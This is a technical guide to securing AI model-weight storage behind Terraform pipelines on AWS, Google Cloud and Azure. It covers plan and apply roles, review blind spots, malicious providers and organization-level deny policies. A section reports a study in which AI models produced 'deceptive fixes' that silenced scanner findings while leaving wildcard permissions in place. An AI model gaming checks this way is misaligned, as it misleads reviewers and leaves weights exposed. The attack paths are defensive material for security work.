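AWS's managed ReadOnlyAccess policy is the easiest choice for a plan role. AWS's *ReadOnlyAccess* gives the policy's current text, version 188, edited on July 21, 2026. The policy allows `s3:Get*` and `s3:List*` on every resource. `s3:Get*` includes `s3:GetObject`, so the role can download any file in the account that S3 will decrypt for it. For KMS, the policy allows only actions that begin with Describe, Get or List, none of which decrypts anything.

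Whether the role can read a checkpoint therefore depends on the key that encrypts it. The role can read files under S3's default encryption. It can also read files under the KMS key that AWS manages for S3 in each account, because that key's policy, as quoted in an answer on AWS re:Post, lets every identity in the account that may use S3 decrypt through S3. The role cannot read files under a customer managed key unless somebody has also granted it `kms:Decrypt`.

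Teams that give the plan role permission to decrypt often have a good reason. If a customer-managed key encrypts the state file, the role needs permission to decrypt with that key. But if the same key also encrypts the checkpoints, a plan role that can read the checkpoint objects can decrypt the weights too, so the state and the weights should have separate keys.

Splitting the roles and giving the plan role ReadOnlyAccess can add a route to the weights. If a single deployment role cannot read the weights, an attacker who takes it over has to edit a policy first, which leaves a record. An attacker who takes over a plan role with ReadOnlyAccess can copy checkpoints that have only default encryption without editing a policy, and CloudTrail does not record the copying by default.

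A separate statement in the policy also lets the role open read-only sessions on S3 directory buckets, a faster kind of storage suited to training data and checkpoints. If a team blocks `s3:GetObject` but not `s3express:CreateSession`, the role can still read those buckets.

The role can list and describe the entries in Secrets Manager but can't read their values. But it can read values in Parameter Store, another AWS service where teams keep passwords and settings, because the policy allows `ssm:Get*`. It can also download the code of Lambda functions and see their settings, which sometimes contain credentials. With `iam:Get*` and `iam:Simulate*`, it can read the permissions of every role and test what each one may do, so an intruder could quickly find the roles that can read the weights.

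A policy with "read-only" in its name can still give a plan role access to secrets. AWSSecretsManagerClientReadOnlyAccess, which AWS created in November 2025, allows `secretsmanager:GetSecretValue`. A team may well attach it when plans fail because the plan role can't read a secret.

According to Google Cloud's *IAM roles for Cloud Storage*, the Viewer role's own storage permissions cover little more than listing the project's buckets. But each new bucket also grants access to everyone who holds Viewer on the project. If the bucket uses uniform access, which applies one set of permissions to all its files, that grant includes reading the files. A team that knows about the grant can remove it from the bucket.

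On Google Cloud, a customer-managed encryption key doesn't stop a role that can read stored files from seeing their contents. Cloud Storage decrypts the files with its own service identity, so the reader needs no permission on the key. Viewer is now a legacy role, and Google Cloud describes the newer Reader role as allowing access to view existing data as well as resources. A team should check Reader's permission list for `storage.objects.get` before giving the role to a pipeline.

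Azure's Reader role is the narrowest of the three. Microsoft's *Azure built-in roles for General* lists a single permission for it, `*/read` on the control plane, and no data permissions. Reader can't open files in a storage account, and it can't get the account's keys, because Azure classes listing the keys as an action, not a read. The security company Tenable calls that action a "backdoor-by-design" because it is a management permission that gives access to the data. Microsoft says the least powerful built-in role that includes it is Reader and Data Access.

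Gruntwork's default plan role on Azure adds this action to `*/read`. If the role covers a whole subscription (Azure's equivalent of an AWS account), a plan for an unreviewed change can get the keys of every storage account in the subscription that still accepts keys. If one of those accounts holds the Terraform state, hostile code in the plan can use that account's key to edit the state and influence the next apply, which separate roles are meant to prevent.

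Microsoft (2023) recommends roles such as Storage Blob Data Reader instead, which grant read access to files without exposing the keys. A team can assign that role on the state container alone. A read-only lock on the weight store's account also stops anyone from listing its keys.

| | AWS ReadOnlyAccess | Google Cloud Viewer | Azure Reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files in storage | Yes, unless a customer managed key protects them | Often, through a grant on each new bucket | No |
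| Values in the main secrets service | No, but yes for Parameter Store | No | No |
| Decrypting with the customer's keys | No | No, but storage doesn't require it | No, but storage doesn't require it |
| Storage account keys | Does not apply | Does not apply | No, unless somebody adds the listing action |

### Three grades of plan role

A team can give its plan role less access than the cloud provider's general read-only role allows. Plan roles fall into three grades, each with less access than the one before.

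| | Broad read-only | Metadata and one state file | No cloud credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a plan can still do | Compare almost any resource with its configuration | Compare the weight store's resources with their configuration | Check syntax and types, and run tests against invented values |
| What breaks | Reads of Secrets Manager, a few other lookups, the state lock | Data sources that read secrets, files or other teams' state; new kinds of resource; the state lock | Refresh, state and every lookup |
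| What hostile code could take | Weights without a customer managed key, most state files, stored settings, a map of the account's permissions | The one state file, with any secrets in it, and the store's policies | The repository's code, the job's GitHub token, whatever the runner's network can reach |

Broad read-only access causes the least trouble, but AWS's ReadOnlyAccess policy leaves out some read actions and doesn't allow writing the lock file. AWS's *How do I resolve "Access Denied" errors with the ReadOnlyAccess policy* tells customers to add the missing read actions in their own policy.

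A metadata role can read the settings of the bucket, the key and the roles, plus the weight store's own state file. The AWS provider reads roughly a dozen settings whenever it refreshes a bucket. The pattern `s3:GetBucket*` covers most of these reads and, unlike `s3:Get*`, doesn't match `s3:GetObject`. The team adds a few other permissions by name, such as `s3:GetEncryptionConfiguration` and `s3:GetReplicationConfiguration`.

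Another method is to keep ReadOnlyAccess and deny reads of file contents everywhere except the state file. The deny should cover `s3:GetObject*`, with the asterisk, because S3 has a separate permission for reading old versions of a file. It should also cover session creation on directory buckets. A deny is easier to write than a full list of permissions, but the role keeps everything else in ReadOnlyAccess, including read access to Parameter Store and any permissions AWS adds later.

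Since August 2026, AWS's open-source IAM Policy Autopilot has been able to draft a permissions policy from a Terraform plan file (*IAM Policy Autopilot now supports Terraform plan files*, 2026). The draft covers creating, reading, updating and deleting the planned resources, so a team would keep only the read permissions for the plan role. AccuKnox's *AWS IAM Permissions Reference* lists 403 permissions for the security company's scanner, which inventories whole AWS accounts without reading any file contents. A role for one bucket and one key needs a small fraction of that number.

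The metadata role breaks some ordinary configurations. Data sources that fetch a password or look up another team's state fail. The refresh also fails if Terraform manages individual files in a bucket, because S3 requires `s3:GetObject` even to check a file's size. The first pull request that adds a new kind of resource can't produce a plan until somebody has extended the role, which takes a separate change and an apply.

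The state file mostly determines what hostile code can steal through the plan role. On Azure, the state includes the storage account's keys, so the code can still reach the weights unless the team has disabled key-based access.

Running a plan without cloud credentials is the safest option but the least useful. Terraform can check that the configuration is valid, and since version 1.7 its test command can mock a provider by making up the values the cloud would return. Gruntwork's *Terragrunt Scale* describes a setup step in which new customers run a full plan, apply and destroy cycle before they connect a cloud account. But without the state, Terraform treats every resource as new, so the plan doesn't show the reviewer what would change in the real weight store. A plan that does show this needs credentials, so it has to wait until somebody has read the proposed code.

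The cloud's trust rules also have to enforce this grade. Leaving the credentials out of the workflow does not help if a plan role elsewhere in the company still accepts any branch, because the author can edit the workflow to request that role. The same applies to the metadata role. Hostile code in a plan job can try every role that trusts the repository, so one forgotten role with broad permissions can give it the access that the restricted role withholds.

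A sensible arrangement for a weight store combines the last two grades. The pipeline runs the checks that need no credentials on every new commit. After a reviewer has read that commit, the metadata role produces the real plan in a GitHub environment that requires the reviewer's approval. The reviewer has to act twice, but this adds little work because the repository changes rarely.

### How GOV.UK's read-only role failed, and came back

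Narrow roles fail when people can't do their work with them. *Maintain a read-only IAM role* (2026), a decision record from the team that runs the infrastructure for GOV.UK, the British government's website, describes an example of this among engineers.

Before May 2025, the team had four roles, called ReadOnly, User, PowerUser and Admin. A survey found that most developers used PowerUser by default. ReadOnly didn't include Amazon Athena, a service for querying data in S3, so developers who started the day with ReadOnly had to switch roles to run a query. Most stopped using ReadOnly and so had more permissions than their work required.

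The team replaced the three lower roles with one called Developer, which fitted the work better. But Developer could change or delete running applications, and the team felt that people with its lowest level of access should not be able to cause an outage. In June 2025 it decided to bring ReadOnly back for people who only want to look around, junior staff, and outsiders such as penetration testers. The new role can't read secret values in Secrets Manager or Parameter Store, or any file in S3. The team's rule is that the role should give "no greater level of access than reading the source code would".

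These roles were for people, and an engineer could choose PowerUser for the day. A pipeline always uses the role in its settings, so one person who widens that role to fix a failed plan widens it for every later pull request. The pressure to widen the role is the same, and a failed plan may hold up a whole team. GOV.UK's record suggests that a narrow role lasts when the people using it don't need more. The weight store's configuration covers a few kinds of resource, so its plan role has a good chance of staying narrow.

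The team's rule is also a useful test for plan roles. Someone who can open a pull request can usually read the repository already, so a plan role that reveals only what is in the source code gives that person almost no new information. A metadata role comes close to meeting this standard, except for its access to the state file.

### What the split stops and what it leaves

If the plan role has no write permissions and can't obtain storage keys, code in an unreviewed pull request can't edit the bucket or key policy, create an administrator, set up replication to another account or delete checkpoints. It also can't leave behind a new key or an altered trust policy, so defenders don't have to search the account for changes after the session expires. These are large gains for any company, including an AI developer, for which losing the only copy of a training run would be a disaster.

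Separating the roles leaves the apply role with the same near-administrator permissions, so the pipeline will still carry out a malicious change that gets through review. An intruder who can push to the protected branch, or approve a merge with stolen accounts, doesn't need the plan role. UNC6426 used a stolen GitHub service account to get AWS credentials, so a stricter trust rule would have stopped it only if that account couldn't push to the branch named in the rule.

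Hostile code in the plan job can also reach the apply role through files. If the plan job runs unreviewed code and the pipeline passes that job's working directory to the apply job, the code can replace a provider in the directory, and the apply job will run the replacement with the apply role. The apply job should download its own providers and accept only plans made from reviewed code.

Shared runners cause the same problem. If a self-hosted runner handles both plan and apply jobs without being wiped in between, a program from a pull request can remain there until the next apply. Using separate machines for plan and apply prevents this, as does using a new machine for each job.

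### A compromised provider gets both roles

The split assumes that untrusted code arrives in pull requests and that merged code is safe. A compromised provider breaks this assumption because Terraform runs the same provider program in both plan and apply. After the theft from HashiCorp's build systems in December 2026, the AWS provider itself could be compromised.

Suppose an attacker publishes a malicious version of that provider with a valid signature, and a bot proposes the upgrade. The plan job runs the new version under the plan role. The provider can look up its current role in AWS and behave normally if it is the plan role. The plan lists no changes. The reviewer sees a new version number and new hashes, as with any upgrade, and merges the upgrade.

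At the next apply, the pipeline has to give the provider the apply role's credentials, because the provider is the program that sends Terraform's requests to AWS. HCP Terraform also authenticates the provider for the length of each plan and each apply. The provider makes the changes the reviewer approved and then makes two more, which add an outside account to the bucket policy and the key policy.

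Terraform cannot detect this independently, because it reads the state of the real resources only through the provider. At the next refresh the provider can return the old policies, and the plan will again list no changes. CloudTrail will have recorded both edits, but under the apply role's name and at a time when that role was expected to be editing policies.

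## What reviewers can see before an apply

Once a change to the weight store is ready to merge, review is the main protection left. The reviewer usually works from the edited configuration and the plan. The plan for the checkpoint bucket omits some of the information the reviewer needs most.

### The plan for a new checkpoint bucket

The plan for the checkpoint change lists the settings of the four resources that Terraform will add. If a setting depends on something that doesn't exist yet, the plan shows "(known after apply)".

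| Part of the change | What the plan displays | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Bucket | Its name and settings | The identifier AWS will assign |
| KMS key | The key policy, if the roles it names already exist | The key's identifier |
| Default encryption | That the bucket will use a KMS key | Which key |
| Bucket policy | That the bucket will get a policy | Often the policy's entire text |

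The bucket policy decides who can read the files, so it is the worst value to have missing from a plan. It is a single string that usually contains the new bucket's identifier, and Terraform treats the whole string as unknown if any part of it is. In *New S3 bucket and policy*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum, bullpup597 wanted to show users the policy before they approved a new bucket, but the plan showed only the placeholder. A reply explained that Terraform can't display part of such a string.

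The reply suggested building the policy with the `aws_iam_policy_document` data source, which takes the roles and actions as separate arguments, so the plan can display them and mark only the unknown ones. In the output Amit posted in *Data shown in plan output*, the finished policy is unknown but its statements are visible.

An engineer can also keep the access policy from appearing as unknown in the plan. An S3 bucket's identifier is a fixed prefix plus the bucket's name, so the configuration can write it out in full. Alternatively, the team can create the empty bucket in one pull request and add the policy in the next, since Terraform shows policy changes in full once the bucket exists. A weight store's reviewer can reasonably refuse any plan with an unknown access policy.

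Even with a complete policy, the reviewer can see only which roles it names. Another repository may control who can assume those roles, and this plan won't include that information.

### Commands that run at apply

Terraform lets an engineer attach a command to a resource with a block called a provisioner. The `local-exec` kind runs its command on the runner after Terraform creates the resource, so the command has the apply role's credentials. In *Use provisioners to perform post-apply operations*, HashiCorp tells users to exhaust all alternatives before using a provisioner. Terraform can't include a provisioner's effects in a plan because, as HashiCorp puts it, provisioners "can in principle take any action".

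In *Terraform Providers*, an article for the security company Averlon, Cheezum (2026) demonstrates the result with a resource that carries a destructive command. The plan lists the resource but not the command. A reviewer could easily miss the resource among dozens of ordinary ones from a module, especially since Terraform's `terraform_data` resource type manages no real infrastructure and can exist only to hold a command.

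By default, a provisioner runs only when Terraform creates its resource. If someone adds one to an existing resource, the plan lists no changes, and the command doesn't run until a later change replaces the resource. The reviewer of that later change sees the replacement, but the command isn't in the edited lines.

Terraform can also invoke actions, which are operations that a provider performs, such as calling a Lambda function. A plan can show which function will be called but not what its code will do.

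The commands that provisioners run appear in the configuration, so an automated rule can find them, as Mercari's does. Creating a bucket, a key and their policies requires no provisioners, so a weight store's pipeline can reject all provisioners.

### What a provider can do outside the plan

The provider calculates most of what the plan displays. Terraform's documentation for provider developers describes this step as predicting the "approximate effect" of the apply. If the plan gives a definite value, the provider has to keep that value during the apply and report it afterwards. If the value is unknown, the provider may later set it to anything of the right type. A bucket policy is text, so if the plan shows it as unknown, any policy would satisfy this rule.

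Terraform compares the provider's prediction with the provider's own report, so this check can catch a bug but not a provider that gives false reports. HashiCorp's *Data Consistency Errors* explains that when a provider built with the older development kit breaks Terraform's consistency rules, Terraform by default writes a warning to its log and continues. Few teams turn that log on, so most won't see the warning.

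A malicious provider doesn't have to change the plan. Cheezum hid one inside a module that otherwise worked normally, and the only sign of it was in the output of `terraform init`, so reviewers should read that output too. A long commit history is weak evidence that a provider is genuine, because an attacker can copy a well-known project with its whole history and add a few commits.

Averlon examined more than 5,500 community providers and classified five as malicious, all apparently proofs of concept. It judged 1,091 suspicious, mostly because they made network requests that it couldn't explain, and didn't have enough material to assess another 652. These results suggested a small problem in July 2026, but two months later Aikido reported real malware in Terraform providers.

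### Applying the plan that somebody approved

If a pipeline runs a plain `terraform apply` after a reviewer approves a plan, Terraform makes a new plan, which can differ from the approved one. With `-auto-approve`, it carries out the new plan immediately, including any changes nobody approved. HashiCorp gives a similar warning about command-line runs on HCP Terraform, where the apply that follows a speculative plan is a new run.

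Passing the saved plan to the apply prevents this, because the file lists the actions Terraform will take. The pipeline still has to match each approval to the right file. HashiCorp recommends letting only one plan wait for approval at a time, since applying one invalidates any others made from the same state. Terraform also stops with an error if provider versions differ between plan and apply.

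Some things can still change after approval. A provisioner may run a script from a separate file or a web address, and the saved plan doesn't fix the script's contents. Unknown values are not settled until the apply. Terraform also doesn't refresh its record of the real resources before it applies a saved plan, so it can miss an edit somebody made by hand in the meantime.

tfaction's *Apply safely with Terraform Plan File* describes a workflow that stores the plan from the pull request as a GitHub artifact and applies it after the merge. The advantage is that the plan reviewers see is normally the one that runs. But the job that produces the plan runs unreviewed code, and hostile code could post a harmless plan on the pull request while storing a different file.

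A weight store's pipeline should apply only the second plan, made after the merge. A clean job can display that plan file with `terraform show` for a second approval.

The saved plan file needs protection from editing as well as from reading. Terraform treats the file as already approved, so anyone who can replace it before the apply can have the apply role carry out their own plan. The storage should let only the plan job write the file, and only once. The pipeline can also record the file's hash with the approval and have the apply job check the file against that hash.

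### Policy checks and scanners

Automated checks cover every line of every change, including lines a tired reviewer may miss. Scanners like Checkov compare the configuration with a list of known mistakes, such as an unencrypted bucket. Conftest and Sentinel usually apply the team's own rules to the finished plan.

A weight store needs few rules. They can restrict the bucket and key policies to a short list of roles, forbid changes to the default encryption and reject provisioners. The rules should be in a repository that the change's author can't edit.

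Unknown values weaken these checks too. *Computed/ Known after apply values in Hashicorp Sentinel*, a blog post by tiny, explains that Sentinel treats a value as wholly unknown if any part of it is unknown. If part of a bucket policy is unknown, a rule that looks for outside accounts in the policy has nothing to examine, and a carelessly written rule may pass the change. The rule should fail whenever the policy is unknown. The post also says that data sources with no unknown values appear in Sentinel's state data and not in its plan data, so a rule that searches only the plan can miss them.

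### AI-written fixes that satisfy the scanner

A team with a long list of scanner findings may ask an AI model to fix them. In *TerraProbe*, Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas (2026) tested whether such fixes solve the underlying problem. For each repair, they gave a model a Terraform file and one Checkov finding and asked for a minimal patch. Each of the three models produced 96 repairs, 68 to real modules from public GitHub repositories and 28 to modules in which the researchers had planted one defect.

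The researchers ran five automated checks on each of the 288 repairs. When they could compare the plans from before and after a repair, people also judged whether the repair had fixed the problem.

| Result | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| The targeted finding disappeared | 83.3% | 89.6% | 87.5% |
| Checkov had no findings at all | 10.4% | 8.3% | 12.5% |
| The configuration was valid | 90.6% | 93.8% | 95.8% |
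| Terraform could make a plan | 39.6% | 43.8% | 48.0% |
| Plans before and after were comparable | 38.5% | 42.7% | 47.0% |
| Deceptive fixes among judged real modules | 10 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 8 of 14 |

Alsaid and colleagues use "deceptive fix" for one that clears the finding but leaves the insecurity in place. The term doesn't imply that the model meant to deceive. They report that nine of Gemini's ten cases involved a policy that granted permissions on every resource. The model rearranged the policy so that the scanner no longer detected the wildcard, but the wildcard still applied.

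This kind of mistake could expose model weights. If a role may decrypt with every key in the account, and the weight store's key has the default policy, the role can decrypt checkpoints. When the warning disappears, a reviewer may assume that the permission was removed.

The rates are much less certain than the existence of the problem. Each model had only 14 judged cases from real modules, and nearly all of Gemini's deceptive fixes came from one Checkov rule. None of the repairs to planted defects was deceptive. When the researchers added supporting files so that more real modules could produce a plan, they judged another 31 Gemini repairs and found no deceptive ones. Across both groups, 10 of 45 Gemini repairs were deceptive, which lowers the rate from 71% to 22%. The models are also older than those teams use now, and each had one attempt with a prompt that didn't explain the rule's purpose.

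Nine of Gemini's ten deceptive fixes caused a new Checkov finding, so comparing the full list of findings before and after would have exposed them. But 10 of the 23 good repairs to planted defects also caused new findings, so a new finding is better used to prompt a close human review than to block the change automatically. Alsaid and colleagues also recommend using a tool such as AWS's IAM Access Analyzer to compare the permissions a policy actually grants before and after a change.

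In *Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?*, Firouzi, Bhatt and Ghafari (2026) tested the security of code that models wrote from scratch for Ansible and Puppet, two other infrastructure tools. Across 89 scenarios, only 7% of the scripts were secure. Telling the models to write secure code raised this to 17% for GPT-4o and 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The scenarios deliberately invited insecure answers, so these figures don't describe ordinary requests.

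The same study gives reason for caution about using a model as the reviewer. On 169 insecure snippets from Stack Overflow, more detailed instructions raised GPT-4o's detection rate from 80% to 88%. But among the 19 snippets that gave administrator rights by default, probably the most relevant category here, the number it detected fell from 12 to 7.

### Agents that propose or run changes

*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) sorts AI coding tools by what they can do without permission. With some tools, a person approves individual commands. More autonomous agents plan, write and test a change, and a person judges only the finished pull request. At the highest level of autonomy, people set the agent's policies and handle exceptions. More autonomous agents may also edit infrastructure code and create cloud resources, so a reviewer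 may not see a change to the weight store until its plan is ready for approval.

An agent also needs a way to reach Terraform, such as HashiCorp's Terraform MCP server, which uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools. A company can run one server for many users, each of whom supplies a personal Terraform token so that the server acts with that person's permissions. CERT-Renater's *Multiple vulnerabilities impacting HashiCorp Terraform MCP Server* (2026) reproduces HashiCorp's July 28, 2026 disclosure of three flaws in this arrangement.

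The most serious flaw affected servers running in stateless mode, which handles each request independently. The server cached users' connections to Terraform by session identifier, but requests in this mode had no unique identifiers. The server could therefore use one user's token for other people's later requests, whatever token they supplied. IBM's *terraform-mcp-server vulnerable to cross-tenant credential reuse in streamable-HTTP stateless mode* (2026) gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.

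In the default mode for shared servers, sessions had identifiers, but the server didn't check that a session belonged to the person using it, so anyone who obtained a colleague's session identifier could act with that colleague's token. The remaining flaw needed no login. An outsider could put a Terraform address of their choice in the URL of a web request, and the server would send its own token there. The server blocked such addresses only when they arrived in a request header.

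These flaws matter to review because an approval can be trusted only if it came from the person it is attributed to. If the token belonged to a senior engineer who is allowed to approve changes to the weight store, somebody else's agent could make a request with that engineer's authority, and the logs would attribute it to the engineer.

Version 1.1.0 fixes all three flaws, which did not affect servers run locally for one user. A day later, HashiCorp (2026) disclosed a similar mix-up of users' tokens in its MCP server for Consul, a networking product, so an assessor should test any shared agent server for this problem.

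### A second person or a second click

Two-person review requires someone other than the author to understand the change and be able to stop it. A reviewer who approves an apply after seeing only "4 to add" and a row of green check marks does not meet that requirement.

If an agent opens a pull request under its own account, the engineer who assigned the task may be able to approve it, which can accidentally leave the whole decision to one person. For a weight store, the team should treat that engineer as the author. Approvals should also require a login that no agent or shared server holds, such as one protected by a physical security key.

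The approver should be able to name every role that will gain access to the bucket or the key. An Access Analyzer comparison helps more with this than a longer plan. The approver also needs the authority to reject a change while a training run is waiting, when people are most likely to approve one without checking it properly. Requiring two approvers adds little if neither meets these conditions.

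An assessor can test a review process without reading its written rules by asking whoever approved the last few changes which roles gained access. The team's manager can also arrange a harmless planted change, such as an extra reader on an empty test bucket, and see whether anybody stops it. The pipeline's logs are useful too, because someone who approves a 200-line plan ten seconds after it appears almost certainly hasn't read it.

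## Limits the deployment role cannot lift

A malicious provider and a harmful change approved by a tired reviewer both run with the apply role's credentials. In either case, the weights are safe only if some rule stops the apply role and the role cannot change that rule. AWS offers several kinds of rule that can do this, and most leave a gap that another has to fill.

### How AWS treats a deny

AWS refuses any request that no policy allows. It calls this an implicit deny, and anyone who can add an allow in the right place can undo it. An explicit deny is a policy statement that refuses a particular action. AWS checks every policy that applies to a request, and "even one explicit deny" causes it to refuse the request, whatever the other policies allow.

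To last, a limit on the apply role must be an explicit deny in a policy that the role can't edit. If the apply role writes the checkpoint bucket's policy, it can remove a deny placed there.

### Denies on identities

An AWS organization is a tree of accounts grouped into organizational units. The management account runs the organization, and the rest are called member accounts. A service control policy attached at any point in the tree limits what identities in the accounts at or below that point can do. According to AWS, this includes the root user of a member account. Barking Iguana's *How IAM Policy Evaluation Actually Works*, a blog post, adds that the limits apply to anyone with AdministratorAccess, but to nobody in the management account. Any such policy on the victim's account would have limited the administrator role that UNC6426 created, unless the victim ran production in the management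 account.

AWS's *SCP evaluation* explains that an action needs an explicit allow at every level from the organization's root down to the account. AWS attaches an allow-everything policy by default, which a team can keep while adding denies. For an account that only stores weights, the team can instead replace it with a policy that allows only a few services, such as S3, IAM and CloudTrail. Nobody in the account can then start a virtual machine or a Lambda function. S3 directory buckets also stop working, because AWS policies treat them as a separate service.

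AWS Community's *Quick Guide on How AWS Service Control Policy Inheritance Work* lists two exceptions to service control policies. The first is service-linked roles, which AWS services use for their own work and whose permissions AWS sets. The second, actions that a resource's own policy allows, is too broad. It holds for an outside account that a bucket policy admits, because the organization's service control policies don't cover that account's identities. For a role inside the organization, a deny in a service control policy still overrides the bucket policy.

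### Denies on resources

A compromised apply role could add an outside account to the checkpoint bucket's policy and let that account copy the checkpoints. A resource control policy can prevent this. It attaches to the same tree but applies to the resources in the accounts below it, whoever sends the request. For example, it can deny reads of a checkpoint bucket by any identity outside the organization.

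AWS's *RCP evaluation* explains that when a customer turns on resource control policies, AWS attaches a default one everywhere, which the customer can't detach. The default policy lets every request through to the next check and grants no access itself, so all the protection comes from the denies the customer adds. Resource control policies cover S3 and KMS but not every AWS service, and they don't protect resources in the management account.

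The same kind of policy can require requests to come from the company's own network. Developers that limit outbound traffic from their training clusters need this as well, because those limits don't affect someone who downloads files from S3 to a different machine.

### Permissions boundaries

A permissions boundary caps the permissions of a single role. According to AWS's *Policy evaluation logic*, adding a boundary can reduce an identity's permissions, and removing one can increase them. A deployment role whose boundary omits `s3:GetObject` therefore appears to be barred from reading weights.

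A role that can edit bucket policies can get around the ban. AWS says that, depending on the type of identity, an allow in a resource's policy can take effect despite an implicit deny in a boundary, for example when a bucket policy names one temporary session of a role instead of the role itself. The boundary should therefore explicitly deny reading and decrypting weights.

A permissions boundary is stored inside the account, so a role with broad IAM rights can detach or rewrite it unless a service control policy forbids both. Boundaries are most useful for pipelines that must create roles, because a policy can require every new role to have the same boundary. The pipeline then can't create a role with permissions beyond that boundary.

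### Custody of the key

If the security team keeps the customer managed key in its own account, a pipeline in another account can't edit the key policy. The policy lets a custodian role manage the key, lets the evaluation role decrypt, and gives the training role the permissions it needs for uploads. It omits the default statement that lets IAM policies grant access.

S3 can use a key from another account if the bucket's encryption setting gives the key's full identifier. Barking Iguana points out that both accounts must allow this access and that AWS authorizes each call separately. So if a compromised pipeline gives itself access to the files in the bucket, S3's request to decrypt them still fails.

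The custodian can also disable the key. This soon stops every read of the files the key protects, including reads by an intruder who already holds the evaluation role, but it stops the company's own work with those files too.

A pipeline that controls the evaluation role, or can run commands on the evaluation machines, can still read the weights. The team that manages those machines is therefore part of the weight store's defense, even if it doesn't manage the bucket or the key.

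### A separate account for the weight store

The weight store's own account should hold the checkpoint buckets and almost nothing else, so that no unrelated pipeline needs a role there. Its pipeline runs from its own repository, that only a few people can write to, and uses only approved providers and modules. The trust policy for its apply role names that repository and a protected GitHub environment.

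Two people other than the author approve each change. GitHub can enforce this rule, but administrators may be able to bypass it unless the team disables bypassing.

Company-wide tools can quietly reconnect the weight account to the company's other accounts. When an organization creates a member account, AWS by default adds an administrator role that the management account can assume. A role vending machine or a CloudFormation feature that deploys to many accounts may add more. An assessor should list every role in the weight account that an outside identity can assume, because each one adds a team or pipeline that the company has to trust.

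### The checkpoint bucket under these rules

Suppose the checkpoint buckets sit in a weight account and their key sits in the security team's key account. Both accounts are in one organizational unit. The training and evaluation roles belong to a compute account. The weight account's deployment role may create buckets whose names begin with "checkpoints", tag them and set how long files stay in them. A separate policy role sets access rules and encryption. Deny rules set at the organization level enforce this division.

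| What the deny stops | Main actions | Kind of policy | Who is exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading weights | `s3:GetObject*` | Resource control | Evaluation role |
| Decrypting weights | `kms:Decrypt`, `kms:ReEncryptFrom` | Resource control | Evaluation role; training role for `kms:Decrypt` |
| Changing who can read a bucket | `s3:PutBucketPolicy`, `s3:DeleteBucketPolicy`, `s3:PutReplicationConfiguration`, and changes to access control lists, ownership and the public access block | Service control | Policy role |
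| Changing a bucket's encryption | `s3:PutEncryptionConfiguration` | Service control | Policy role |
| Changing who can use the key | `kms:PutKeyPolicy`, `kms:CreateGrant`, `kms:ReplicateKey` | Service control | Key custodian |
| Taking over an exempt role | Creating, deleting or editing those roles or their trust policies | Service control | Nobody in normal operation |
| Escaping the rules | `organizations:LeaveOrganization`, `cloudtrail:StopLogging`, `cloudtrail:DeleteTrail` | Service control | Nobody |

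The table does not include creating or tagging buckets, so the deployment role can still do both. The deny rules should identify checkpoint buckets by name. If they relied on a tag, the deployment role could remove the protection by removing the tag.

If an attacker takes over the deployment role, the resource control policy stops them from downloading a checkpoint. They also can't add a reader to the bucket policy. If the deployment role has IAM rights, the attacker may be able to create an administrator role, but the new role is in the same account and isn't exempt. Deleting the policy role and creating another with the same name could otherwise get around this, because AWS checks this kind of exemption against the role's name. The control in the row on exempt roles blocks that. The attacker could also try to take the account out of the organization so that none of these policies would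 apply, which is why the control in the last row forbids it.

The row on exempt roles also has to cover the compute account, since the evaluation role is in that account. Someone still needs permission to start evaluation machines with that role, and the deny rules can't block this route to the weights without stopping the evaluations.

First setup needs a few exceptions to the deny rules, because someone has to create the resources they protect. The organization's administrators create the two accounts. The custodian creates the key, since a new key's policy must normally let the key's creator change that policy later. The deployment role then creates and tags the empty bucket, and the policy role sets the bucket's encryption and gives the training and evaluation roles access.

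The bucket briefly has no access policy, but this is safe because the training machines are in another account and can't upload anything until the bucket policy allows it. A ready-made bucket module may run all of this in one apply and fail halfway. The configuration needs two parts, each with its own state file.

Two people on the security team control access to the policy role, and two others can hold the custodian role. The administrators of the management account can grant temporary exceptions by editing the organization's policies. They can also add another deny on the setup role that takes effect at a set time, so that the exception ends on schedule even if everyone forgets about it.

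### Google Cloud and Azure

| AWS | Nearest equivalent on Google Cloud | Nearest equivalent on Azure |
|---|---|---|
| Service control policy | IAM deny policy on a folder or the whole organization | None that customers can write for any action; Azure Policy blocks chosen settings |
| Resource control policy | VPC Service Controls perimeter | Network rules on the storage account, which Azure Policy can require |
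| Permissions boundary | Principal access boundary policy | Conditions on the right to assign roles |
| Key in another account | Key in another project, with weaker effect | Key vault in another subscription, with weaker effect |
| Separate account | Separate project in its own folder | Separate subscription in its own management group |

Google Cloud's deny policies work much like AWS's explicit denies and can exempt named identities. They don't support every permission, so a team has to check that they cover the ones it needs to deny. VPC Service Controls draw a perimeter around chosen projects and can stop someone with valid credentials from copying files to a project outside it.

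Azure Policy blocks requests to create or change a resource if its settings would break a rule, such as a storage account that accepts account keys. If administrators assign the rule to a management group, which sits above subscriptions, a pipeline with the Owner role on one subscription can't remove it. A read-only lock on a storage account stops a pipeline with the Contributor role from listing the account's keys, and the pipeline can't delete the lock with that role. The lock also blocks ordinary changes to the account, which is tolerable if they are rare.

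Holding the key elsewhere protects less on these two clouds, because their storage services decrypt files for anyone with permission to read them. Training software can restore the second check by encrypting checkpoints before uploading them, with a key the pipeline can't reach. The evaluation software then has to decrypt them itself, which takes engineering work and may slow loading.

### Someone still has to deploy the guardrails

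Anyone who can write these rules can also remove them. A pipeline in the management account that deploys the organization's policies is more powerful than the pipeline it restrains, because it can lift the limits on every account. One could object that the guardrails only move the problem to the management account's pipeline.

The objection is correct about power, but a pipeline's exposure also matters. An ordinary deployment pipeline runs plans many times a day for anyone who can open a pull request, using providers, modules and scanners from outside suppliers. The rules for a weight store may change a few times a year. Their repository needs few authors and no scanner, and it can do without plans on unreviewed changes.

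Sharing suppliers would undo much of the benefit of separate pipelines. If both pipelines install the same new release of the AWS provider, one malicious release compromises both. Mandiant's *Proactive Defense* (2026) reports that attackers target trusted security scanners, code libraries and AI developer tools because these have elevated privileges in build pipelines. The guardrail pipeline should therefore use a different tool or an older provider version that the team has already reviewed.

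A company can also do without this pipeline by having two people with physical security keys read the approved text from the repository and enter it through the AWS console. This is slow, and typing policies by hand makes mistakes more likely. A mistaken deny rule can halt a training run or lock a team out of its storage, so the policies need to be tried on a test account first.

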